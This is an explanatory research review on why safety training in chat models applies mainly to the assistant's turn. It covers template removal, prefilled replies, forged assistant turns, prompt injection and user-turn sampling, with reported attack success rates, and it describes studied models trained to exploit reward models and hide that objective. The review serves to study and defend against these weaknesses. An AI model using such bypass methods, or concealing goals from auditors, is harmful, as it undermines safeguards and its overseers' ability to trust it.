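# Why safety training fails to carry across conversation roles in chat models: forged turns and the weakly aligned user role

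## How is a conversation turned into text with roles?

A chat model is a language model trained to hold a conversation, usually as an assistant. The model receives the conversation as one long sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks). Labels inside the sequence assign each stretch to a role: the system, the user, the assistant, the assistant's private reasoning, or a tool such as a web browser. Companies train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but that training mostly affects what the model writes as the assistant. A model that refuses a request as the assistant may write the same request itself when it continues the user's message. It may also comply with the request if someone else has written an earlier reply in which the assistant seems to have already agreed.

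Roles began as labels that users typed into their prompts. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces them to users of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 continued whatever text it was given, so it might follow "What is 1+1?" with "What is 2+2?". People got answers by typing "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it, because the training data contained plenty of dialogue in that layout. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once offered developers a similar interface, in which they sent a single string with the labels "Human" and "Assistant" typed into it. Anthropic has since deprecated it in favour of an interface that takes a list of messages. With ChatGPT in 2022, OpenAI moved the labels into software, where users could not change them. Roles for tools and private reasoning followed, each added to meet an immediate engineering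 need.

### From a list of messages to a token sequence

*Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and the software to run them, uses a two-message conversation as an example. The user asks, "Which is bigger, the moon or the sun?" and the assistant replies, "The sun." An application stores the conversation as a list of two items, each with a role and some content. A chat template, a fixed set of formatting rules, then converts the list into tokens. In a common layout, each turn consists of an opening marker, the name of the role, the message and a closing marker.

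When the model is about to answer, the sequence stops partway through the second turn. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, write such a prompt as a chain of pieces. With q for the question, it reads

x = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ q ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

where ⊕ joins pieces end to end, b opens a turn, e closes it, and r₁ and r₂ are the role names "user" and "assistant". The last two pieces, b ⊕ r₂, form the assistant header. From there the model does what every language model does. It computes a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the process repeats until the model produces the closing marker.

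The header makes the model answer. Without it, Hugging Face warns, the model may continue the user's message instead. A developer can also write the first words of the reply after the header and leave the turn open, so that the model continues from there. This is called a prefill, and it has ordinary uses. For example, if the reply already begins with the opening characters of a data record, the model will most likely continue the record.

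Templates differ between chat models, even those built on the same base. Hugging Face gives the example of two models based on Mistral-7B. One template puts markers around the user's messages and leaves the assistant's replies unlabeled, while the other uses a marker to name each speaker. A model performs far worse when a conversation is formatted with the wrong template.

A user who could type a boundary marker could end their own message and begin a new one in a more trusted role. To prevent this, modern templates use special tokens as markers, which are entries in the model's vocabulary that only the template should be able to insert. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, gives each token a number from a fixed list, and the opening marker has its own number.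 If a person types the same characters into a message, the tokeniser instead cuts them into ordinary tokens, perhaps a bracket, a word and another bracket. The real marker and the typed copy look identical on a screen, but the model receives the marker as one token and the copy as several.

The role name after the marker is usually an ordinary word, the same token that "user" would be in any sentence, so a user can type the role name but not the special token that marks the boundary. The reliable way to tell who wrote a stretch of text is therefore to find the most recent special token before it and read the role name directly after that token. Edelman and colleagues point out that a transformer, the type of network behind modern chat models, needs only two layers to do this. But ordinary training does not force a model to use this rule, and typed imitations of a marker still fool current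 models.

### Which tokens the training counts

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text, whoever is supposed to be speaking. Post-training then turns this text predictor into a chat assistant, using conversations in the template's format, and includes the safety training. In its supervised part, the model learns from example replies. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is commonly

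L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and mₜ is a switch, or mask. It equals 1 on the assistant's tokens and 0 everywhere else. For the conversation about the sun, counting each word and punctuation mark as one token and ignoring line breaks, the mask looks like this:

| Part of the sequence | Tokens | mₜ |
|---|---|---|
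| Opening marker and the name "user" | 2 | 0 |
| The question | 10 | 0 |
| Closing marker | 1 | 0 |
| Assistant header | 2 | 0 |
| "The sun." | 3 | 1 |
| Closing marker | 1 | 1 |

Four of the 19 tokens count in training, including the final marker, because the model has to learn when to stop. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, makes the same division. The application sets the role of a message, and the model generates the content and the signal that ends the turn.

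Suppose the model gives the four counted tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. The loss, with natural logarithms, is then 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 + 0.05, or about 1.07. The question adds nothing, however probable its tokens are. Without the mask, if its ten tokens had a geometric mean probability of 0.1, the question alone would add about 23. Most of the loss would then come from predicting what users ask, which is of little use for building a good assistant.

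According to Ye and colleagues, developers mask both user and tool tokens. The model still learns to read those tokens, because its predictions in the assistant's turn draw on them through attention, the mechanism that passes information from earlier positions to later ones. But it gets no direct practice at writing them. Reinforcement learning, which usually follows the supervised part, also focuses on the assistant's turn. The model writes replies as the assistant, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

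Some recipes omit the mask. Hugging Face's own training example, which includes the moon and sun conversation, formats the whole conversation and trains on it with the standard language-model recipe. A model trained this way does learn to write user turns, though only from what the users in the data happened to say. Even with a mask, training on the assistant's replies can change the text the model produces for other roles, because the same weights produce all of it. The size of this effect has to be measured, since it can't be worked out from the formula.

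### What authority each role is meant to carry

Roles also indicate whose instructions the model should follow. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that several kinds of attack shared an underlying cause, which was that models often gave text from users and strangers the same priority as the instructions of the application they were running in. One such attack is prompt injection, in which text from a less trusted source gains the authority of a more trusted one. For example, an email assistant might forward the whole inbox because a message it read contained an instruction to do so. Wallace and colleagues compared such models to a computer that runs every program with the full rights of the operating system.

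The proposed remedy was the instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by role. System messages come first, then user messages, then the model's own outputs, and finally tool outputs. The model should still follow a lower-ranking instruction if it doesn't conflict with higher-ranking ones. For example, if a system message sets the model up as a car salesman, it should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but it should not sell the customer a car for a dollar. The model should ignore conflicting instructions where possible, and refuse if it can't otherwise proceed.

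In the 2024 paper the application's developer writes the system message. OpenAI has since reserved the system role for itself and added a developer role beneath it. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the resulting order as system, developer, user, tool, and turn it into a procedure. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting from the top. Then, going down the ranks,

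Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN, so only responses without the PIN are allowed. The user asks for an answer in Spanish, which narrows the set to Spanish responses without the PIN. A web page then contains an order to print the PIN. No remaining response satisfies that order, so the set doesn't change. Read strictly, the formula ignores more than it needs to. If a user asked for Spanish and the PIN in one message, the request for Spanish would be ignored too. Guo and colleagues' written explanation says that only the conflicting instructions are dropped, which is surely what they intend.

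Sources differ on how to rank the assistant's own earlier messages. Wallace and colleagues ranked them above tool outputs, while Guo and colleagues leave them out of the order. The *Model Spec* puts assistant and tool messages at the bottom, with no authority, and adds that the model should not let its own previous messages affect how it interprets higher-ranking principles. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, but the changes described in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not concern the ranking. On paper, then, the assistant is not bound by an earlier message in which it seems to have agreed to something.

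But text can steer a model without giving it orders. Ye and colleagues note that past assistant text sets the persona, the traits the model goes on to show, and that a model is supposed to trust its earlier reasoning and act on its conclusions. Reasoning would be pointless if the model didn't do this. The hierarchy ranks commands and offers much less guidance on text the model takes for its own words or thoughts. Even for commands, it describes how a model should behave, and training has only partly instilled that behavior.

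### Who can write into which role

How reliably a role label shows who wrote the text under it depends on who is able to put text there, and that depends on how a person accesses the model.

Someone typing into a chat box has the least choice of role. The provider's software puts everything they enter into the user role and adds the markers, and a marker typed by hand becomes ordinary tokens. The user role can still contain other people's words, since a user may paste in a document that a stranger wrote. The *Model Spec* describes the role as a catch-all for data as well as the place for what end users say.

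A developer who reaches the model through an API, the interface through which one program calls another, has much more control. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the service by default keeps no record of the conversation between requests, so the developer sends the full history each time. Developers may write the earlier assistant messages in that history themselves, and OpenAI allows this too. Forging an assistant turn, which means presenting text as something the model said earlier when it did not, therefore doesn't require breaking into the system. It uses a documented feature that also lets developers write sample exchanges to show the model a preferred style. The model receives the same kind of message when someone uses the feature to invent a reply in which it agreed to cause harm.

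A prefill is an assistant message placed at the end of a request for the model to continue. Anthropic now accepts prefills only on Claude 4.5 and earlier models, and returns an error on all others. It still allows an invented assistant message earlier in the conversation if a user message follows it.

A web page's author never addresses the model directly. Their text reaches the model when a tool fetches the page, and the software labels it with the tool role. The author controls the words in that turn but not its label. Wallace and colleagues call an attack by this route an indirect prompt injection, as opposed to a direct one from the user. The attacker wants the model to mistake a few of those words for the user's.

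Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters can be downloaded, faces none of these limits because they build the token sequence themselves, including the real special tokens. They can put any text in any role, omit the assistant header, or end the sequence just after the marker that opens a user turn and let the model write the user's next message, which is called user-turn sampling. Outsiders usually need the weights to do this because chat services normally add the assistant header automatically.

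How a model behaves when it writes in a role is separate from how far it trusts text it reads in one, and good results on the first are weak evidence about the second. The loss mask is relevant to writing. The *Model Spec* states that OpenAI's models are designed to play only one participant, the assistant, whereas user-turn sampling makes a model play the user. The instruction hierarchy is relevant to reading, as are forged assistant turns and injected web pages, where the model writes in its usual role but the problem is in the preceding text. A prefill involves both, since the model reads words it did not choose at the start of its own reply and then continues from them.

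## What does safety training cover, and what does it leave out?

When developers mask the user's tokens out of the loss, safety training can only reward or penalise what the model writes after the assistant header. For example, a training example might pair a dangerous request with a reply that begins "I can't help with that." The model predicts the word "I" from its internal state at the last token of the header, directly before the reply. If the model gave "I" a probability of 0.02 before training, the word adds 3.91 to the loss. Raising the probability to 0.9 cuts that to 0.11. The rest of the refusal follows easily after the first word or two. Training therefore pushes the model hard to determine, by the end of the header, whether it will refuse, but doesn't push it to show any sign of refusal while reading the user's message or to refuse when it writes in another role.

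*Trojan Horse Prompting* (2025) argues that much safety data shows a user asking for something harmful and the assistant declining, and that this teaches the model to refuse harmful text that carries the user's label. A model with a general sense of what is dangerous could still apply it in any role, so this doesn't prove that a model must learn so narrow a rule. Several groups have tested how far models apply what they learn across roles.

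### Where a model settles on refusing

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied six open chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They focused on the fixed tokens between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the reply, which they call the template region. These are the user turn's closing marker and the assistant header. Template tokens before the instruction can't hold any information about it, because a model reads from left to right.

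Their first measurement used attention heads, the individual units of a model's attention mechanism. For each head they computed

δ = α(harmful) − α(harmless)

where α is the average share of attention that goes from the last input position to a given region. They matched each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length. With harmful requests, some heads shifted strongly toward the template region, and few shifted strongly away from it. The instruction showed the opposite pattern. One head in Llama-3-8B moved from the noun "tea" in the request to the word "assistant" in the header.

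Attention weights show where a head takes its information from, but not whether that information affects the outcome. To test this, Leong and colleagues used activation patching. They ran a model on a harmful request and replaced some of its internal values with those from the matching harmless request. They then measured how far the model moved toward complying, using a linear probe on the last layer that told harmful and harmless inputs apart with 98.7% accuracy on average. Patching a handful of important heads in the template region moved the model a long way, while patching the same heads in the instruction moved it very little. In most models, a large gap remained as they patched more heads.

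The template tokens are the same in every conversation, so any information they hold about a request must have come from the request. The experiment shows only that the last position gets this information mostly through the template tokens, and much less directly from the request.

Leong and colleagues then kept up the replacement while the models wrote their replies, without changing the request. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, this made the models comply about as often as established jailbreaks did, or more often. The difference was clearest on the two Llama-3 models, which had resisted some of those jailbreaks well. A model that looks better defended may therefore depend more on this shortcut. An outsider can't intervene this way without the weights, and the intervention is drastic, so the result is better evidence of where the decision forms than of how easily someone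 could attack a deployed model.

Ordinary jailbreak prompts also seem to affect the template region. In Llama-3-8B, a probe for harmfulness gave lower readings throughout that region when an attack succeeded. When an attack failed, the reading started low but rose sharply in the middle layers, to about the level of a plain harmful request.

If the check happens mainly before the reply, one remedy is to keep checking during the reply. Leong and colleagues found that probes trained on the template region also recognised harmful content in the first 50 tokens of a response. At each new token, they compared the internal state x with the harmfulness direction d. If x · d exceeded a threshold, they replaced x with x + αd, which strengthens the signal and tends to trigger a refusal. The table gives attack success rates, the share of attempts in which the model complied. AIM is a hand-written prompt,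 AmpleGCG generates suffixes to append to a request, and PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly.

| Model | Attack | Normal operation | With the check during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | AIM | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | AmpleGCG | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | PAIR | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | AIM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | AmpleGCG | 29.6% | 3.1% |
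| Llama-3-8B | PAIR | 56.6% | 16.2% |

The method doesn't change the model's weights, so the model still has the shortcut it learned. Leong and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and don't claim that every aligned model has the problem.

### What happens when the template changes

If refusal depends on the template, removing the template should weaken it. Jiang and colleagues had already tested this in 2024, on models that are now old. They sent each model 520 harmful instructions in the model's own template, with no template, and in ChatML, a layout OpenAI designed for its own models. By their simpler measure, an attack succeeds if the reply contains no stock refusal phrase.

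| Model | Own template | No template | ChatML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5.6% | 90.6% | 52.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.0% | 65.2% | 12.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.4% | 17.1% | 5.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.1% | 65.4% | 1.3% |

Refusal matching overstates the danger, because a model without a template may ramble without refusing. Jiang and colleagues also had a safety classifier judge the replies, which put Vicuna's rate without a template at 40.4% rather than 90.6%. Llama-3's rate still rose from 0.0% to 50.0% when the template was removed. Removing the template also helped other attacks. One set of automatically generated jailbreak prompts succeeded against Llama-2 9.0% of the time with the template and 99.2% without it.

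Llama-3 refused almost as reliably under ChatML as under its own template, with its failure rate rising only from 1.1% to 1.3%. Its tokeniser doesn't know ChatML's markers and split them into ordinary pieces, so the model received none of the special tokens that surrounded its safety training. Its refusals therefore can't depend on those exact tokens. A more plausible explanation is that Llama-3 refuses when it can tell that an assistant is about to answer a user, and the words "user" and "assistant" in a foreign layout are enough to indicate this. With no template, nothing indicates whose turn it is, and the model may fall back on continuing text, which would explain the jump to 65.4%.

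This fits the patching results if the effect depends on the position between request and reply. A foreign template also puts tokens there, which could gather the same information. Repeating the patching experiment under a foreign template would test whether they do.

Some models failed often under a layout other than their own. Vicuna's failure rate was 52.3% under ChatML, and GPT-3.5's was 86.2% under Vicuna's plain template, compared with 9.6% under its own. Vicuna and Llama-2 share a vocabulary and started from the same pretrained model, so neither the tokenization of the markers nor pretraining explains why Vicuna failed so much more often than Llama-2. The difference must come from post-training. Evidently, only some safety training produces refusals that survive a change of format.

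*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, September 2026) tested three small models on HarmBench with four versions of the prompt: the full template, the template without the tokens that mark the boundaries of the sequence and its turns, the template without the role markers, and the request alone.

| Model | Full template | No boundary tokens | No role markers | Bare request |
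|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2% | 16.4% | 22.3% | 35.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6% | 15.7% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 17.7% | 32.4% | 48.8% | 32.1% |

Every deletion made every model less safe, but for Gemma and Qwen, removing only the role markers did more damage than removing the whole template. A partial template may confuse these models more than none, although the experiment doesn't show why. Gemma also became only slightly less safe when it received the request with no template, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that refusal depends on the template in every model.

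The main experiment in the study concerned training. In knowledge distillation, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to each token. Budathoki and colleagues used the loss

L = (1 − α) L_CE + α L_KD

with α = 0.5. The first term rewards the student for predicting the reference reply and the second for matching the teacher. Both terms score only the reply, as a loss mask does. The training data contained ordinary instructions and nothing harmful, and the students had already had safety training. One version of each student trained with its chat template and another with the same text stripped of control tokens. All of them then took the safety tests in the normal chat template.

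Training on harmless examples weakened safety more when the examples were in the chat template than when they were in plain text. On SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, Gemma's attack success rate rose from 16.0% to 51.4% with the template and to 19.2% without it. On HarmBench, Qwen's rose from 17.7% to 30.8% with the template and barely changed without it. Llama's rose substantially in both cases, from 12.2% to 39.8% with the template and to 29.8% without it. Localised safety would explain most of this pattern. If the model had learned to refuse directly after the assistant header, each harmless example in the chat template would train it to comply at that same point, while plain-text examples would train it to comply elsewhere. Budathoki and colleagues similarly propose that repeated harmless training in the chat format overwrites what the model had learned to associate with role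 tokens.

They also looked for the change inside the models. For each layer they took the average internal state on harmful prompts, subtracted the average on harmless ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a "refusal direction" r:

r = (μ_harm − μ_safe) / ‖μ_harm − μ_safe‖

In Gemma, training with the chat template changed this direction substantially. Its cosine similarity to the original was 0.53, where 1 would mean no change, compared with 0.99 after training on plain text. The distance between harmful and harmless prompts along the direction fell from 369 to 176 with the template, but only to 356 without it.

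Other results are harder to explain this way. When the researchers used the chat template for only the student or only the teacher, most of the damage disappeared. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench was 18.3% with the template for the student alone, slightly below the 19.2% with the template for neither. Budathoki and colleagues call the student's template the main driver, but their figures better support the combination of the two as the cause. The damage also spread beyond the chat format. On bare requests from SORRY-Bench, the Gemma student trained with the template complied 71.5% of the time, up from 19.9% before distillation.

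They also could not trace the loss to one part of the template. When they removed the boundary tokens at test time, the students trained in the chat template were still 6 to 9 percentage points less safe than the originals. When they removed the role markers, the gap was 2.4 points for Llama and 8.2 for Gemma, while the Qwen student was 3 points safer than the original. The experiments cover small models, one kind of training data and a method that adjusts only a few added weights, so full retraining might give different results.

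### When the reply has already begun

The second family of attacks in the 2024 experiments, which Jiang and colleagues call message overflow, leaves the template intact and amounts to prefilling the start of the harmful answer. Starting the reply with a short, generic agreement to help raised the success rate on Llama-3 from 1.1% to 92.1%. When another language model wrote the openings for each request, the rate reached 100% with five attempts. The same two methods reached 46.0% and 51.0% on Llama-2, 70.2% and 95.0% on Gemini Pro, and 56.0% and 68.3% on Claude 3 Opus. The classifier gave lower figures for Claude, 24.2% and 48.1%.

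Llama-3 almost always refused after a foreign header, but almost never after its own header plus a few words of agreement. Refusal seems to depend on whether the model itself writes the first words after the header. Researchers call this weakness shallow alignment because the protection is concentrated in the opening tokens of a reply.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that the model still keeps track of the danger once a harmful reply is under way. They cut off harmful and harmless replies at intervals of 25 tokens and inserted a fresh assistant header at each cut. A linear probe on the model's internal state at that header then classified the reply so far as harmful or harmless, with more than 99.5% accuracy across a range of open model families. Probing at the last ordinary token of the reply was much less reliable. Probing at the single word "assistant"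 also worked well, often better than at the end of the full header, while probing at a line break worked worse.

A second header also brings back refusals. In the simpler version of the defence, the software periodically copies the conversation, adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If a refusal appears, the software stops the original reply and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy. The other version generates no extra tokens and stops the reply if the probe detects harm.

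Zhang and colleagues tested the header and the probe on Gemma-2-9B after inserting the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer. Across four sets of harmful requests, the unprotected model refused 0–1.3% of requests. Adding the header raised the refusal rate to 79–94%, and the probe stopped at least 99.7% of replies. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, refused fewer than a quarter of requests after a 100-token prefill. With the header added back, it refused more than 95%, even after a 500-token prefill.

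The two versions of the defence gave different results on a distilled DeepSeek model. The model seldom refused even when it received a new header, yet the probe still caught almost every harmful reply. Its internal state distinguished harmful from harmless text but had little effect on what it wrote, so recognising harm and refusing are partly separate. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the probe still stopped more than 99% of harmful replies in Gemma-2-9B. In the distillation study, harmless training halved the distance between harmful and harmless prompts in a smaller Gemma. These results need not conflict, because a probe can still separate two groups that have moved closer together.

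Some of the probe's accuracy may come from recognising the style of one model. Zhang and colleagues used a jailbroken GPT model to generate both the harmful examples for the probe and the long harmful prefills, but took the harmless examples from other collections. Their tests with jailbreak prompts are more convincing on this point because each model wrote its own harmful reply. On Gemma-2-9B, the probe cut the success rate of four such attacks from more than 50% to 2%, and it stopped only 0.4% of replies to XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words in them.

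The probe requires access to the model's internal states, so only whoever hosts the model can use it, and a few harmful tokens may reach the user before it stops the reply. The simpler version may matter more as evidence about safety training, because it only recreates the position where the model was trained to refuse, without adding any information about the preceding text or any instruction to reconsider.

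### Refusals that form elsewhere

Reasoning models, which write out private reasoning before they answer, complicate the account. Hundreds of tokens may separate the assistant header from the answer, and whether the model refuses can be settled within them. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested prompts that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, depending on its reasoning. To find the sentences that settled the outcome, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model complete it ten times from that point. They chose prompts on which the reasoning mattered most, so the experiment doesn't show how often reasoning settles the outcome. But on those prompts the header alone can't have determined whether the model refused, since it was the same each time.

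A model's tendency to refuse can also drop at template tokens. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a linear probe to predict refusal and applied it to every token of a model's reasoning. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted chance of refusal rose to about the level found in safer models as the model worked through a harmful request, then held steady. It dropped abruptly at the fixed template tokens that close the reasoning, and the model complied. In better-aligned models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, the drop was small or absent.

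Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads in the deeper layers. Disabling 3% of the heads lowered attack success rates to below 10%. The closing tokens are the same for harmful and harmless requests, but the drop occurred only for harmful ones, so those heads must have been responding to earlier text. Cutting the reasoning short reduced the drop and made the models refuse more often. A junction between two parts of the template thus gathers information from earlier text, and training determines whether the result makes refusal more or less likely.

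Refusal also depends on the form of the expected answer. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, letting them either answer freely or only pick a letter from a list of options. With free answers, the first token of a typical refusal, usually "I", gradually became more likely from layer to layer. With a forced letter, the models jumped to the correct option in their middle layers, and the format suppressed refusal. This pattern held in all three subjects, although the models' usual refusal rates differed widely by subject. A single letter leaves no room for the words these models normally use to begin a refusal, so the result would be expected if safety training had mainly taught them how to open a reply.

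### Harmful material inside harmless tasks

In the cases so far, the user asked for something harmful, but a user can also supply harmful text and ask for something ordinary, such as a translation. In March 2026, Chu, Qu and colleagues tested this in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*. They had an uncensored model write harmful passages, kept the 1,357 that a moderation system flagged, and combined each with nine everyday tasks. They then gave every combination to nine chat models and used the same moderation system to judge the replies.

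On average across the tasks, GPT-5.2 produced harmful output 35.5% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 38.9% and Llama 3 only 4.3%. Newer models weren't reliably safer, since the older GPT-4 Turbo had a rate of 21.7%. Translation had the highest average rate across the models, at 51.2%. The lowest was 7.1%, for a task that took only the topic from the passage and left the model to supply the content.

That contrast suggests that the models are more careful with harmful content they write themselves than with harmful content they pass along. Chu and colleagues tested this more directly with 94 hateful passages and six of the models. They asked each model to write social media posts about a fictional character, using either the supplied text alone or the text plus the model's own knowledge. GPT-4 Turbo's rate of harmful output was 32 percentage points higher with the supplied text alone. The two Llama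 models produced no harmful output in either case.

When Chu and colleagues told the models to check the material for safety before translating it, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 100% to 27.7%, and the other five models' rates fell below 5%. The models' verdicts on a passage also matched what they did next more than 93% of the time. The models could recognise the material as harmful, but often didn't act on this unless they were told to check. In the DeepSeek result above, too, the information was present inside the model but had little effect on the reply.

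Llama 3 and Gemma were more likely to translate harmful text when it was buried in harmless text. Chu and colleagues built inputs of ten segments and varied how many were harmful. Llama 3 produced a harmful translation 29 percentage points more often when only one segment was harmful than when all ten were, and Gemma 49 points more often. This may be because a message made up entirely of abuse resembles the harmful requests from safety training closely enough to prompt a refusal, while a request to translate a long document with one abusive paragraph does not.

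Whether all of this counts as failure is debatable. Chu and colleagues judge the models by a professional code under which translators should refuse material that could harm the public. But moderators, courts and historians need translations of vile texts, and the person asking already has the original. A faithful translation of a harmful passage will also usually count as harmful, so for this task the measure mostly records whether the model completed the translation. Even if the models should translate such texts, it is hard to explain why adding the one-sentence reminder changes their behavior so much. It should make little difference to models following a considered policy on supplied material.

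A simpler explanation is that the training data may not cover translation tasks with harmful source text. Chu and colleagues read 500 samples from hh-rlhf, a large public collection of the human preference judgments that developers use in safety training, and found none that resembled such a task.

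## Is the model less safe when it writes the user's turn?

User-turn sampling, in which the model writes the user's next message, can test how widely safety training applies. If training changed what the model writes in general, its user messages should also be cautious, but they may not be if training changed only how it writes as the assistant.

A theory from Anthropic makes the narrower effect seem likely. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, because predicting a speech or a forum thread requires some model of the person writing it. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant. Each training example shifts the model's picture of the Assistant toward a character who would give that reply. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code can start expressing a wish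 to harm people, and why they don't when the training prompts explicitly ask for it, since writing bad code on request doesn't suggest malice. On this view, the simulated user is a separate persona that draws on the same knowledge as the Assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah say they are unsure how complete the theory is.

A bad result when the model writes the user's turn can mean three things. The model may disclose something it was trained to conceal as the assistant, which is a concealment failure. It may write dangerous material that it would refuse to write as the assistant, which is a content-safety failure. Or it may write poorly as a user, for example by repeating itself, which is not evidence about safety either way. Most of the research concerns concealment and fluency, but content safety matters most for this question.

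### Secrets the assistant was trained to keep

The clearest evidence comes from a model that Anthropic trained to hide an objective. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 errors in reward models, the systems that score replies during reinforcement learning. According to one document, reward models score recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the errors, and it began to exploit the other five too. They concluded that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. They also used hostile questions and prefilled replies to train it to hide this objective.

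The secrecy training applied only to the assistant's replies. To test whether it carried over to the user's turns, the researchers wrote nine opening questions about the model's goals and behavior and let the model write the rest of each conversation, including the user's later messages. They sampled 100 conversations per question. The simulated user's messages revealed information about the reward-model errors in 11 of the 900 conversations, or 1.2%. The assistant's rate was 0.2%, which would be about two conversations.

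In the published example, the simulated user accuses the assistant of hiding something, gets bland answers, and then asks about the fictional Oxford study that first described the errors. The user never confesses to anything, but an auditor who had never heard of the study would learn from that question what to ask about. In about half of the conversations, the model left out the marker that should open the assistant's turn, so the division between speakers was less clear-cut than the two percentages suggest.

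The researchers' other tests weaken the case that the user's turn is special. Given an empty prompt with no roles, the model revealed the information in 12 of 500 samples, or 2.4%, twice the rate for the simulated user. When it completed plain sentences describing the assistant's strange behavior, the rate was 11.4%. Marks and colleagues warn that all of these techniques may look better than they are, because the model had read the secret in plain text in the invented documents late in its training. In the discussion under the announcement, also titled *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, one of the researchers called simulating the user "only marginally effective" and said having the model complete descriptions of the assistant was much more effective.

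These results suggest that secrecy was strongest in the assistant's replies, weaker in the user's messages and weakest outside the chat format. But the tests used different prompts, and a sentence that already describes the assistant's odd behavior makes an explanation of it more likely. The simulated user made only 11 disclosures, so I would put little weight on the exact ranking.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) reported much higher success. They trained models to know the user's gender, follow an encoded instruction, or give hints about a secret word, and to deny having that knowledge. A smaller model then tried to guess the secret using various techniques. User-turn sampling and prefilled assistant replies both succeeded more than 90% of the time for the gender and the encoded instruction. Chance would give 50% for gender, and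 the guesser had five attempts at the instruction.

These figures aren't comparable with the 1.2% from the Anthropic audit, where the model chose what the user would say. Cywiński and colleagues wrote the beginning of the user's message, in which the user confirms a guess, so the model only had to fill in the secret. Their technique therefore combines a change of role with a prefill. Since prefilling the assistant's reply was also highly effective, the change of role may have added little.

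Both techniques did poorly on the secret word. Training had strongly suppressed that English word, and the techniques worked better when the researchers also asked for it in another language. In this case the training did carry over to the user's turn, but its effect looks more like a block on one word than a general tendency to withhold the secret.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They trained some versions on example conversations and others on documents describing the behavior, then trained all of them not to confess it. An investigating agent, run by Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses at its behavior. The table shows how often one of the guesses was right.

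| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat plus prefilling, user-turn sampling or text completion, with the agent writing the inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat plus prefilling, with generated inputs | 51.6% |
| Chat plus user-turn sampling, with generated inputs | 53.2% |
| Chat plus text completion, with generated inputs | 58.0% |

User-turn sampling helped only when another model supplied 20 or 100 varied contexts, each with a system message and sometimes a short exchange. The results evidently depend heavily on what comes before the user's turn. Some of the improvement may also come from the agent getting more samples, because agents often used the tools poorly when they had to write the inputs themselves.

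The gains came mostly from models trained on documents. For the hardest group, models trained on conversations and then given the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. User-turn sampling is therefore not a reliable way around concealment, even though the training had targeted the assistant's replies.

User-turn sampling worked best on a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely uncovered this behavior. With generated contexts, user-turn sampling led the agent to the right answer in 15 of 16 runs on a document-trained version of the model and 14 of 16 on a conversation-trained one. The model kept writing users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to test how the model treated people from different companies.

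When Sheshadri and colleagues used conversations to instill a behavior, they computed the loss only on the assistant's messages. The model wrote users from Anthropic even though that stage hadn't directly trained it to do so. Training on the replies had apparently changed which users it expected. This leaks information about the training data, but it doesn't mean that the simulated user had worse values than the assistant.

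### Dangerous content in the user's voice

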